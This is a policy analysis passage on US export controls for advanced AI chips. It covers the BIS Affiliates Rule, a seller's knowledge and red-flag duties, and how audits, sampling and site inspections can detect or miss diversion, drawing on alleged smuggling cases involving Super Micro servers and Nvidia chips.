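BIS tried to address part of this problem with the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, which covers foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. These parties include those on the Entity List, those on a separate list of military end users, and some of the people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

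Listed companies' stakes are added together, so a buyer is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent, even though neither controls it alone. Indirect ownership also counts. BIS borrowed this idea from the Treasury's sanctions rules, which test each link in an ownership chain separately. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the buyer is covered because each link reaches 50 percent, even though the listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 25 percent.

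The Affiliates Rule would mainly move work from BIS to sellers. At present, BIS has to find and name a listed company's subsidiaries one by one. Under the rule, a new subsidiary would be restricted from the day it was formed, and a seller could no longer rely on its absence from the list. The drawback is that exporters of all kinds of controlled goods, most of them unrelated to AI, would have to trace their foreign customers' owners through the registers described above.

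For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule would add most where the headquarters test gives no clear answer. If a listed Chinese company and a local investor each owned half of a data centre company in Malaysia, its lawyers could dispute whether it has a Chinese parent. The rule would apply either way, because a half share held by a listed company is enough.

The 50 percent rule would not cover a company that is 49 percent owned by a listed party, unless other listed parties owned enough to bring the total to 50 percent. It would have applied to Nettrix only if Sugon or other listed parties had owned at least half of it, and the founders' past work for Sugon would not have counted. It also would not have applied to Janford, Hao Global or Earthmade, which were American companies with no known listed owner.

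The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. In July 2026, Miller & Chevalier expected it to return that November because the suspension would lapse automatically. Instead, BIS extended the suspension without inviting public comment. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries.

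Unless BIS acts again, sellers will have to start applying the 50 percent test when the two-month extension ends on January 10, 2027.

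## What a seller must know and ask

A seller may do nothing wrong by selling chips to a pass-through buyer that looks genuine, in a country where the sale needs no licence. The same sale is illegal if the seller expects the buyer to send the chips on to China. The difference is the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR covers more than certainty.

### What counts as knowledge

A seller has knowledge of a fact if it knows the fact is true or substantially certain to become true. It also has knowledge if it has "an awareness of a high probability" of the fact, in the definition quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. BIS can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, a salesperson who reads that a server will be installed in Shenzhen knows where it is going. A salesperson who sees several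 signs that a server is going to China and stops opening the customer's emails may also have knowledge.

BIS has to show that the seller was aware of a high probability, even if it can only infer this from what the seller ignored or avoided. Carelessness alone is therefore a weak basis for a case, although the EAR also call this standard "reason to know", which in everyday language might cover a seller who should have realised the truth but carelessly did not. In 2004 BIS proposed moving the definition closer to that everyday meaning by adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the words "high probability", but those words are still in the definition.

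### When BIS expects a seller to ask

Under BIS's "know your customer" guidance, a seller first looks for red flags, signs in a transaction that oblige it to ask further questions before shipping. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the buyer says and need not verify it. If it finds one, it must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

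BIS also tells sellers not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them. Its example is a company that instructs its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a company is not protected just because a salesperson kept a suspicion from the compliance department.

BIS lists 29 red flags. The general ones include a customer who has little business background, offers cash for something very expensive, turns down routine installation or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Another is a product that does not fit the buyer's business; BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Janford's alleged purchases closely match this red flag. BIS also lists a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. A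 seller applying that red flag to Nettrix would have had reason to ask about the founders' links to Sugon.

### Red flags for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on May 13, 2025, adds 11 red flags drawn from smuggling schemes that BIS had identified. The guidance applies to American customers as well as foreign ones. The right-hand column below matches each red flag with checks that BIS recommends in the same document or that follow directly from the red flag, because BIS does not assign an inquiry to each one.

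| Red flag | What the seller can ask or check |
|---|---|
| The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022 | When was it founded, and what will it use the chips for? |
| It bought some before then, and far more afterwards | What new business explains the increase? |
| It gives only a home address, for more chips than one person would use | Where will the servers run? |
| It has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | Can it produce a business licence? |
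| The installation address or the location of the ultimate parent is unknown | Who owns it, and where is the parent's headquarters? |
| The recipient is in a business that does not need many AI chips, such as a mail centre | Who is the actual end user? |
| Its address matches or resembles that of a party on a U.S. restricted list | Are the two connected? |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Does it have premises of its own? |
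| The buyer is in a country where the chips need a licence | Has anyone obtained the licence? |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Will it confirm this in writing, and can someone visit? |
| A cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Who are its customers, and will it train AI models for Chinese companies? |

BIS also recommends closer scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, because they could give Chinese companies access to a large number of chips. It suggests that customers sign a certificate naming everyone involved in the transaction, and promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to their own customers.

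Most of these inquiries produce a document that the buyer has written or signed, which a smuggler can provide as easily as an honest buyer. The main exception is a visit to the data centre by the seller or an independent auditor, which BIS calls a best practice but does not require. Avellar and Grunewald say sellers currently check a company mostly by collecting its name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also compare these with the local business register.

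Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for high-risk sales, with software that searches corporate records for links to restricted companies. They rate this moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer could still get around it. They give a low rating to checking whether an order fits the buyer's line of business, since a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order.

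### Do the rules discourage sellers from checking?

There is an argument that the knowledge standard itself leads to weak checks:

1. A seller is liable only for what it knew or had reason to know.
2. Its liability usually ends once a distributor resells the chips.
3. Asking more questions gives the seller more knowledge, and so more liability.
4. A seller therefore gains little by looking further.

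If a seller ships without a required licence, BIS can impose a civil penalty whatever the seller knew. Since November 2026, most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have required a licence. If a seller obtains one and the approved buyer then forwards the chips to China, the seller's liability still depends largely on what it knew.

BIS has also begun to use the wider part of the definition against companies. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) says that BIS's $95 million share of the Cadence settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know". Michael Huneke, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025), called the Cadence case the first significant corporate case to rest on awareness of a high probability rather than actual knowledge. A smaller settlement in August 2024 had used the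 same standard.

However, the Cadence case is a limited precedent for a chip seller fooled by a shell company. Huneke notes that Cadence's own employees in China took part in efforts to evade the controls. BIS would have a harder case against a company whose staff were all deceived.

The claim about resale is more accurate, since a server maker is generally not responsible for what a reseller does without the maker's knowledge. But the maker must still consider who the distributor will sell to. BIS considers it a red flag when a seller does not know the ultimate owner or user, particularly for advanced computing goods, where it would expect a seller to have this information. A seller can ask a distributor to name the next customer and refuse to supply chips for unnamed customers.

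Some duties also continue after the sale. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), anyone who has made a statement in export paperwork must tell BIS if a material fact changes. A seller also risks a violation if it repairs or upgrades a server it knows went to China without a licence. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). But these duties depend on the seller finding out what happened, and the general guidance doesn't require it to track every server after delivery.

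Asking more questions can create a legal problem. A seller that asks for a data centre's address and discovers a shipping office now has a red flag that it must resolve, whereas a competitor that never asked can still rely on the buyer's paperwork. But BIS warns against self-blinding, and a seller that deliberately avoids bad news can be treated as having known it. BIS also usually counts a policy of avoidance against a company when it sets a penalty. Asking can also protect the seller, because a documented, convincing answer resolves the red flag and lets the sale proceed.

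But the warning against self-blinding covers information that comes to a company "in the normal course of business", so a seller that has never visited its customers' data centres does not violate it merely by continuing not to visit. The May 2025 guidance makes it harder for such a seller to claim that nobody told it what to look for. The guidance still consists largely of recommendations, and BIS invites companies to consider whether they are worth adding to existing practices.

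The argument fails for a seller that ignores a red flag, but it is quite strong for one that sees nothing odd and doesn't investigate. The second seller loses a sale if it investigates and finds a smuggler, and will often face no penalty if it doesn't. Well-prepared pass-through buyers benefit most from this.

### Why most flagged buyers may be honest

Even a seller that wants to catch smugglers will have trouble telling them apart from honest customers. Suppose a seller has 1,000 buyers, 20 of which are shell companies, and its screen catches 80 percent of the shells but wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest buyers. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, not to estimate how common shells are or how well real screens work.

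| Hypothetical buyers | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest companies | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The screen flags 114 companies, of which only 16, or 14 percent, are shells. The other 98 are honest companies flagged by mistake, and they outnumber the shells because far more buyers are honest. Staff who investigate these cases will find an innocent explanation about six times out of seven, and may come to treat the investigations as a formality.

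Most people would not call a 14 percent chance a "high probability", so the flag alone would be poor evidence of knowledge. If the screen had picked up a real red flag, the seller would still have to investigate to move the 14 percent up or down. If the seller then visited all 114 companies, and the visits were as accurate as the original screen, they would flag about 13 of the 16 shells and 10 of the 98 honest companies. More than half of the companies flagged twice would be shells, so a second flag would be a much better reason to refuse a sale.

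A second check helps only if it uses different evidence from the first. If the seller screens a buyer's incorporation papers and then asks the buyer for a letter confirming them, a forger can defeat both checks. A visit to the data centre or a call to its electricity supplier would be harder to fake.

The problem is worse for sellers with many young cloud companies among their customers. An honest cloud company founded in 2024 could raise three of BIS's red flags, because it cannot have bought chips before October 2022, its website may be thin, and its data centre may not have power yet. If the screen in the example wrongly flagged half of the honest companies, it would flag 506 companies in total, and only about 3 percent of them would be shells. A seller could reduce these false alarms by ignoring recent founding dates, but smugglers also use new companies.

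It makes more sense for the seller to treat a company's age as a reason to ask for other evidence, such as a signed lease on data-centre space, a power contract, the names of the first customers and the source of the money. A genuine start-up should have at least some of these before it spends $100 million on servers. These checks would not expose a buyer that has a working data centre but intends to forward some of the servers it buys.

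The four shells that the screen misses could still buy many chips, because a smuggler may order hundreds of servers while an honest small company orders two. A screen that catches 80 percent of shells therefore does not necessarily catch 80 percent of the chips they are trying to buy. Sellers could mainly visit companies that place large orders, but smugglers would then have a reason to divide their orders among several companies.

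### The Zheng, Kelly and English orders

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle servers to China through Thailand. English ran an IT distributor in Georgia, Kelly a consulting and systems company in New York, and Zheng a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. The allegations describe a seller's checks in unusual detail because both of the orders they cover failed.

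In October 2023 English, claiming to act for a Thai company, allegedly ordered 750 servers from a California supplier for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. English signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. A purchase order from December 2023, which CRN found in the court papers, covers only 232 servers worth $61.8 million. CRN reports that the supplier was probably Super Micro, which prosecutors did not accuse of wrongdoing in this case.

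The supplier became suspicious when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of an upcoming compliance review. It replied that Zheng's company was based in China, that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email, and that American companies could not sell to buyers headquartered in China. These were the right points to raise, but the supplier raised them because of a mistake by English, who might have avoided suspicion by leaving Zheng off the email or adding someone with a Thai company's email address.

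The chipmaker, probably Nvidia, then did its own review in early February and could not verify the end user in Thailand. According to CRN, the chipmaker's employees expressed suspicions about the sale, which led the supplier to put the order on hold and refund the payment. The supplier's questions exposed the problem, but the chipmaker's attempt to confirm that the buyer was real seems to have stopped the sale.

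The signed certificate did not stop the alleged scheme. In April, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers, naming a different Thai company and signing another end-user certificate. That deal also fell through, though the Department of Justice does not explain why. The group's text messages suggest that they did not take such paperwork seriously. When Kelly wrote that someone needed more details about English's company, customers and revenue, English allegedly replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

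Nvidia cites the case as proof that its checks work, and they appear to have worked here. Nvidia tried to find the end user behind its immediate customer, which many sellers in a long supply chain never do. The order was also very large. Earthmade's alleged order for 27 servers, placed in the same month that the supplier questioned English's order, may have attracted much less attention. The allegations do not establish what checks the manufacturer made.

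The government learned of the scheme separately, when BIS received an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of English's correspondence. Refusing an order protects the seller but does not by itself alert other sellers or lead to an arrest. After the first order had failed, Kelly was allegedly still drafting a message to recruit new partners in March 2024.

### Buying chips inside the United States

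English ordered servers for export, so the supplier knew that export rules applied. A smuggler can avoid discussing export rules with the supplier by buying through an American company and taking delivery in the United States. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complains that the law is designed to keep chips from leaving the country but does not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside it. He says smugglers often face charges only for evading customs, and he wants Congress to require closer scrutiny of customers before the goods reach a port.

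An ordinary domestic sale gives BIS no licence application to review, but the law still applies to the buyer and seller. BIS forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction, even one between two American companies, knowing that a violation is intended. An older version of *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations also addressed people who held controlled goods intending to export them illegally. Prosecutors do not have to wait for the chips to leave the country. They charged Zheng, Kelly and English over orders that the supplier never filled.

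Sellers have no general legal duty to investigate a domestic buyer who raises no red flags. The May 2025 guidance covers domestic customers, but an honest seller can still accept the explanation of an American customer that looks ordinary. A due diligence law could require sellers to identify the end user in every case and keep evidence that they did.

Such a law would also produce many false alarms, because most American buyers presumably have no connection to smuggling. If only two of the 1,000 buyers in the earlier example were shells, the same screen would flag about 101 companies, fewer than two of them shells. Congress could limit the burden by applying the duty only to large purchases. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar trigger for audits of sellers' customer checks, based on how many restricted chips a customer buys within 12 months. A smuggler could stay under the limit by buying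 through several companies, so sellers would need a way to tell that the purchases were connected.

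## What a compliance audit can and cannot detect

In a compliance audit, a company or an outside auditor checks whether sales followed the export rules and whether the goods are at their recorded locations. The term covers at least five kinds of work, some of which never involve looking at a server. Avellar and Grunewald rated how hard each kind is to evade.

| Check | Evidence | Who supplies it | A false buyer that would pass | Rating |
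|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Licences, export filings, invoices, shipping papers, warehouse receipts | Seller, shippers and buyer | A pass-through buyer that receives the servers at the stated address, then forwards them | Low |
| Reviewing the seller's know-your-customer (KYC) files | Ownership records, searches of restricted lists, notes on red flags | Seller, largely from what the buyer sent it | A shell company whose forged papers the seller checked in good faith | Medium |
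| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | End-use declaration, company register, annual reports | Buyer and public registers | A real computer or cloud company buying for someone else | Low |
| Counting equipment on site | Servers, serial numbers, inventory lists | Buyer, which controls access; seller, which knows what it sold | A buyer with good replicas, or one that moves the servers afterwards | High |
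| Inspecting by video | Live pictures of the building, racks and serial numbers | Buyer's cameras or staff | Either of the buyers in the row above, or one that transmits a synthetic video | Medium |

Avellar and Grunewald considered three kinds of adversary: a well-funded organisation linked to a government, a commercial buyer using shell companies or intermediaries, and a company set up to broker illegal sales. They rated a method high if all three would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated adversary could get around it, and low if a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it on its own. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than on tests, so "high" does not correspond to any known percentage of smugglers caught.

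### What auditors can learn from paperwork

To trace export documents, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one from the manufacturer to its final address. The auditor compares the licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations match, then checks these documents against the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records.

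A document check can expose a seller that shipped more than its licence allowed, or shipped to someone the licence did not cover. It would probably not have exposed the 27 servers that Earthmade allegedly sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. If the servers arrived there as declared, the documents would match at every step, and any later shipment to China would appear in someone else's records. Avellar and Grunewald think the practical use of document checks is to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

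An auditor reviewing KYC files checks whether the seller's staff searched the restricted lists, identified the buyer's owners and resolved any red flags. The auditor does not investigate the buyer, so a seller can do all of this properly and still sell to a smuggler. The review is more useful for catching a seller that avoided asking questions, though such a seller may also omit customers it doesn't want to discuss. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could find these omissions by automatically comparing sellers' KYC reports with their licences and shipping records.

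Some existing audits are undemanding. Carlson and Huneke (2024), in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, discuss a U.S. Senate subcommittee's investigation of how semiconductors reached Russia. An audit official at one chip company told the subcommittee that audits of distributors were "not difficult" and were "scripted". The subcommittee recommended that manufacturers audit all their distributors every year. Carlson and Huneke object that if a few companies are responsible for most diversion, giving every distributor the same easy audit will hardly reduce it. They would focus on the riskiest distributors and audit them much more thoroughly.

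Comparing a buyer's business with its order would have raised questions about Janford, the supposed realtor, but not about Earthmade, which sold computers.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another kind of audit for cloud companies, which they rate medium. The auditor uses allocation logs, bills and usage data to calculate how much computing each customer has done, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed in use and the running time. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access makes these records more important, although it limits the computing capacity available to Chinese companies, not the computing they do with it. The logs belong to the cloud company, and a customer can stay below a limit by renting from several providers.

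### A consistent story can be false

Suppose a smuggler claims to run a data centre in Malaysia. It signs a certificate naming the data centre as the destination, produces a lease for the building and draws up an inventory of every server. An auditor compares the documents and finds that they agree, but they agree because the same people prepared them. Carlson and Huneke describe audits of this kind as "garbage in, garbage out". They can show that the buyer's story is consistent, but not whether it is true.

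The earlier example of 1,000 buyers, 20 of them shell companies, shows how little a clean result may mean. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 percent of the honest buyers and 90 percent of the shells have papers that satisfy the auditor. Then 931 honest buyers and 18 shells pass. The share of shells falls only from 2 percent of all buyers to 1.9 percent of those that passed, so passing is almost no evidence of honesty.

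Now suppose the auditor gets records directly from the electricity company, and only 20 percent of the shell companies pass, while honest buyers pass at the same rate as before. Four shell companies would pass, making up about 0.4 percent of all buyers that pass.

A visit to the buyer's premises can have the same weakness as a paper audit if the buyer chooses the date, the building and which rooms the auditor sees. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied on routine facility inspections. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each country. The comparison is inexact, because Iraq was hiding activities it had not declared, while a chip smuggler declares servers that are no longer there. But in both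 cases, inspectors need information that does not come from the party they are inspecting.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data for diverted chips. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. A buyer's own inventory might never have revealed them. However, C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so this method would also miss a server that a smuggler described as something else. The total is also tiny compared with estimates of smuggling, which run to billions of dollars.

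### The cost of faking a large data centre

One objection is that a false story becomes too hard to maintain when the order is large. A buyer that claims to operate 1,000 servers needs premises, electricity, technicians and customers, and must account for them at every audit. Each person who helps with the deception could make a mistake or go to the authorities. English's alleged scheme ran into trouble after he added the wrong people to an email.

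Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, because evasion takes resources, and the resources needed add up when auditors use several methods together.

How much harder it is to fake a large site than a small one depends on the evidence the auditor checks. Forging a lease for a building that holds 1,000 servers is little harder than forging one for a building that holds ten. Electricity use is much harder to fake. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them could need 10 megawatts, and the electricity company would know whether the site was using close to that much. The smuggler's best explanation may be that the servers are still in their boxes, but the auditor could then ask when they will be running and return to check.

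The potential profit is large as well. At the price in the alleged Earthmade order, about $281,000 per server, 1,000 servers would cost $281 million. A smuggler who resold them for 5 percent more would have about $14 million to cover expenses, enough to pay for a warehouse and many forged documents. The objection is therefore most convincing for small smugglers and for audits that include physical evidence or records from outsiders. It is weak for a large order that an auditor has checked only on paper.

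### Checking a sample of servers

An auditor doesn't need to examine every server to discover that many are missing. Suppose a third of a buyer's servers have gone. The auditor chooses 10 at random from the seller's list of serial numbers and asks to see them. Each has a two-thirds chance of being there, so the chance that all 10 are there is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent. The probability of finding at least one gap is

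1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 98%.

The chance of finding a gap depends on the share of servers missing, not on whether the buyer has 300 or 30,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. If 1 percent are missing, checking 10 servers finds a gap about 10 percent of the time, and the auditor would need to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on auditing confidential data, gives similar results. If each record has a 10 percent chance of selection, an auditor will almost certainly select at least one of 50 bad records, but has only a 10 percent chance of selecting a single bad one. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose a large diversion than the loss of a few servers.

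The same paper notes that a reviewer who selects a bad item detects it only by also recognising what is wrong. A smuggler can exploit this by putting replicas in place of the diverted hardware. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case did this with thousands of non-working servers.

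Suppose replicas now stand in for the missing third, and each has a 95 percent chance of passing the auditor's examination. For each server selected, the auditor has a one-third chance of choosing a replica and then a 5 percent chance of noticing. The probability of finding at least one replica among 10 servers is

1 − (1 − 0.05/3)^10 ≈ 15%.

The table gives the chance of detection for different numbers of servers and different tests, still with a third of the real servers gone.

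| Chance that the test exposes a replica | 10 servers checked | 50 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 15% | 57% | 81% |

With the weakest test, the auditor would have to examine about 240 servers to get back to a 98 percent chance of detection. Using a better test on 10 servers would be far easier.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the weak test works, because they treat each replica as an independent chance of detection. Replicas from the same workshop are likely to have the same flaws, so an auditor who is fooled by one may be fooled by all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 5 percent chance that the auditor knows how to recognise this kind of replica at all, and the probability of detection cannot exceed 5 percent however many servers the auditor examines.

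Reading a serial number is a weak test because a smuggler can copy the number onto another machine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the labels for tampering and physically probe the equipment to confirm it works. They also suggest a more demanding test, in which the inspector turns on the server and has the chip identify itself with a built-in cryptographic key. A copied label would not help a smuggler pass this test. Their high rating for on-site inspections seems reasonable if inspectors do these things, but too high if they only count boxes and read labels.

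The auditor should also choose the sample, keep it secret until the visit and go to the servers in person. If staff bring out the 10 sampled machines instead, they have time to put the expected labels on other machines.

To choose a sample, an auditor needs a reliable list of the hardware that should be on site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record what a buyer has received over time, not what it has now. BIS requires inventory logs from data centres in a special pre-approval programme, but its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep them. An auditor who knows only the rough total can still spot a large discrepancy during a visit without checking serial numbers, for example if a buyer has received thousands of servers but its building has room for only a few hundred.

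### How many visits would be enough?

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, calls random on-site inspections the "gold standard". Auditors would count the servers at a data centre and examine a few closely. The proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. The annual cost is equal to 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

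ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* earlier proposed that BIS itself carry out random checks. It estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. Smuggling on that scale is easier to detect than the diversion of a single chip because it would involve thousands of chips.

Both numbers would have to rise if inspectors often visited the right place but missed the diversion. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates this effect for a different problem, the search for small groups of AI chips hidden at ordinary sites. In one scenario, inspectors need 24,112 visits a year if they always find the chips when they visit the right site, and 48,224 if they find them half the time. By the same reasoning, chip auditors who spotted only one in 20 diversions at the sites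 they visited would need about 20 times as many visits. At that rate, the proposal by Grunewald and Aarne would still cost only about 0.1 percent of the purchase price, but it would require 1,400 inspections a month for every million chips.

### Notice before a visit

The best measurements of the effect of advance notice come from restaurant inspections. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske 2020) studied restaurants in Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls, where a health inspector often visits several in one trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, while the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. The same restaurants received 21 percent more penalty points when they were inspected first than when they were inspected later in a trip, and 31 percent more citations for the violations most directly related to food poisoning. The difference was mostly in problems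 that staff could fix quickly.

A smuggler cannot bring 1,000 servers back from China in an hour. Preparing replicas or borrowing servers from another company may take days or weeks, so two days' notice might help a smuggler very little and a month's notice a great deal. The Las Vegas result applies more directly to a buyer with several data centres, because a visit to one warns the staff at the others. The staff could also move the same servers from site to site ahead of the auditor. Auditors can guard against this by visiting the sites on the same day, or by recording serial numbers at each one and looking for repeats.

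U.S. drug regulators have had a similar problem abroad. In *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, the Food and Drug Administration complained that foreign drugmakers often had weeks to prepare for inspections, while American ones usually had no warning. The agency still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at the foreign plants, so advance notice does not make an inspection useless. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, has also raised the problem of inspectors relying on the company they are inspecting for translation. An auditor who does not speak the warehouse staff's language would have the same problem, even with no financial stake in the sale.

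A private auditor generally cannot enter a data centre without permission. A seller that wants surprise visits therefore has to put them in the sales contract, before it has any reason to suspect the buyer.

### Inspection by video

A video audit saves the auditor a trip but usually has to be scheduled in advance. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) studied health inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, where inspectors switched to scheduled video calls for hospitals, nursing homes and similar places during the pandemic. Other food businesses continued to get surprise visits in person. For five violations that inspectors could test for equally well in either format, the video inspections found 53 percent fewer, so much of the drop probably came from the advance notice rather than the video format.

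When inspectors returned to these kitchens in person, they found 28 percent more violations of all kinds than before the switch. The kitchens had apparently become less careful while they knew when the next inspection was coming. Smugglers are very different from hospital cooks, so the percentages do not carry over to data centres, but there is little reason to think smugglers would make less use of a warning.

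Avellar and Grunewald describe two forms of video inspection for data centres. In one, fixed cameras watch the servers continuously, so once they are installed the buyer gets no advance notice of an inspection. In the other, the buyer's staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs. Both are vulnerable to AI software that generates convincing fake video in real time. To make faking harder, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, and can require cameras whose identity can be verified cryptographically. Fixed cameras can also film each other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

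These precautions help establish that the video is live and comes from the right camera, but not that the servers in it are real. Someone on site can open a case or feel whether the machine is warm, while a remote auditor has to ask the buyer's staff to do it.

### Servers that move after the visit

Even an honest and thorough count of chips can be out of date a week later. In December 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using thousands of banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers took the chips to China after the chips had cleared inspection in data centres in other countries. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that Nvidia or its partners had reportedly installed and tested the servers in Southeast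 Asia before dealers took them apart. The dealers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move.

The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia called the smuggling claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). Nvidia also said it had no evidence of data centres built to deceive it. But if the report is accurate, even a perfect inspection at installation would have found real, working servers in the right place.

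Repeated visits reduce this risk if the buyer cannot predict them. A buyer that expects one audit every January can ship its servers to China in February, almost a year before the next audit. Under the schedule that Grunewald and Aarne propose, a 95 percent chance of detection over six months is equivalent to about 39 percent each month. A smuggler would still have a better-than-even chance of getting through the first month undetected, and the servers could be running in China by then.

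Carlson and Huneke recommend comparing data over time, because information from a single moment may have little value. For example, a data centre's electricity use should not fall sharply while its owner claims to be running the same number of servers. Technical checks on a chip's location could cover the periods between visits. When an auditor finds that servers are missing, it is usually too late to get them back, but the seller can still refuse the buyer's next order.

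## Two audits examined: Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia, and Megaspeed

The two largest known cases of alleged AI chip diversion both involve buyers that a seller had audited. Super Micro, the California server maker, sent auditors to a Southeast Asian customer that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of its servers. Prosecutors allege that conspirators set up replica servers for the auditors to find. In the other case, Nvidia counted the chips held by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and at first could not find more than a third of them.

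Most of what is known about the first case comes from an indictment. The broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, but his plea does not prove the case against anyone else. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board, has pleaded not guilty. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Nvidia or Megaspeed.

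### The customer called Company-1

The indictment refers to the Southeast Asian customer only as Company-1. Bloomberg has reported that it was OBON, a Bangkok firm, according to Grunewald.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives to order the servers. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. Company-1 then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the conspirators supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. If these allegations are true, Company-1 was a pass-through buyer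 in the strict sense.

Prosecutors treat the whole $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme. But in their March 2026 announcement, they gave a figure for servers diverted to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the conspirators allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth. At about $281,000 per server, the price in the alleged Earthmade order, that is about 1,800 servers, or roughly 90 a day for three weeks. The real number was probably lower, because the newest servers cost more. A genuine cloud company installing 1,800 servers in those three weeks would have needed about 18 megawatts of new data-centre capacity.

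### Where would the servers go?

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, planned with Company-1's executives how to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

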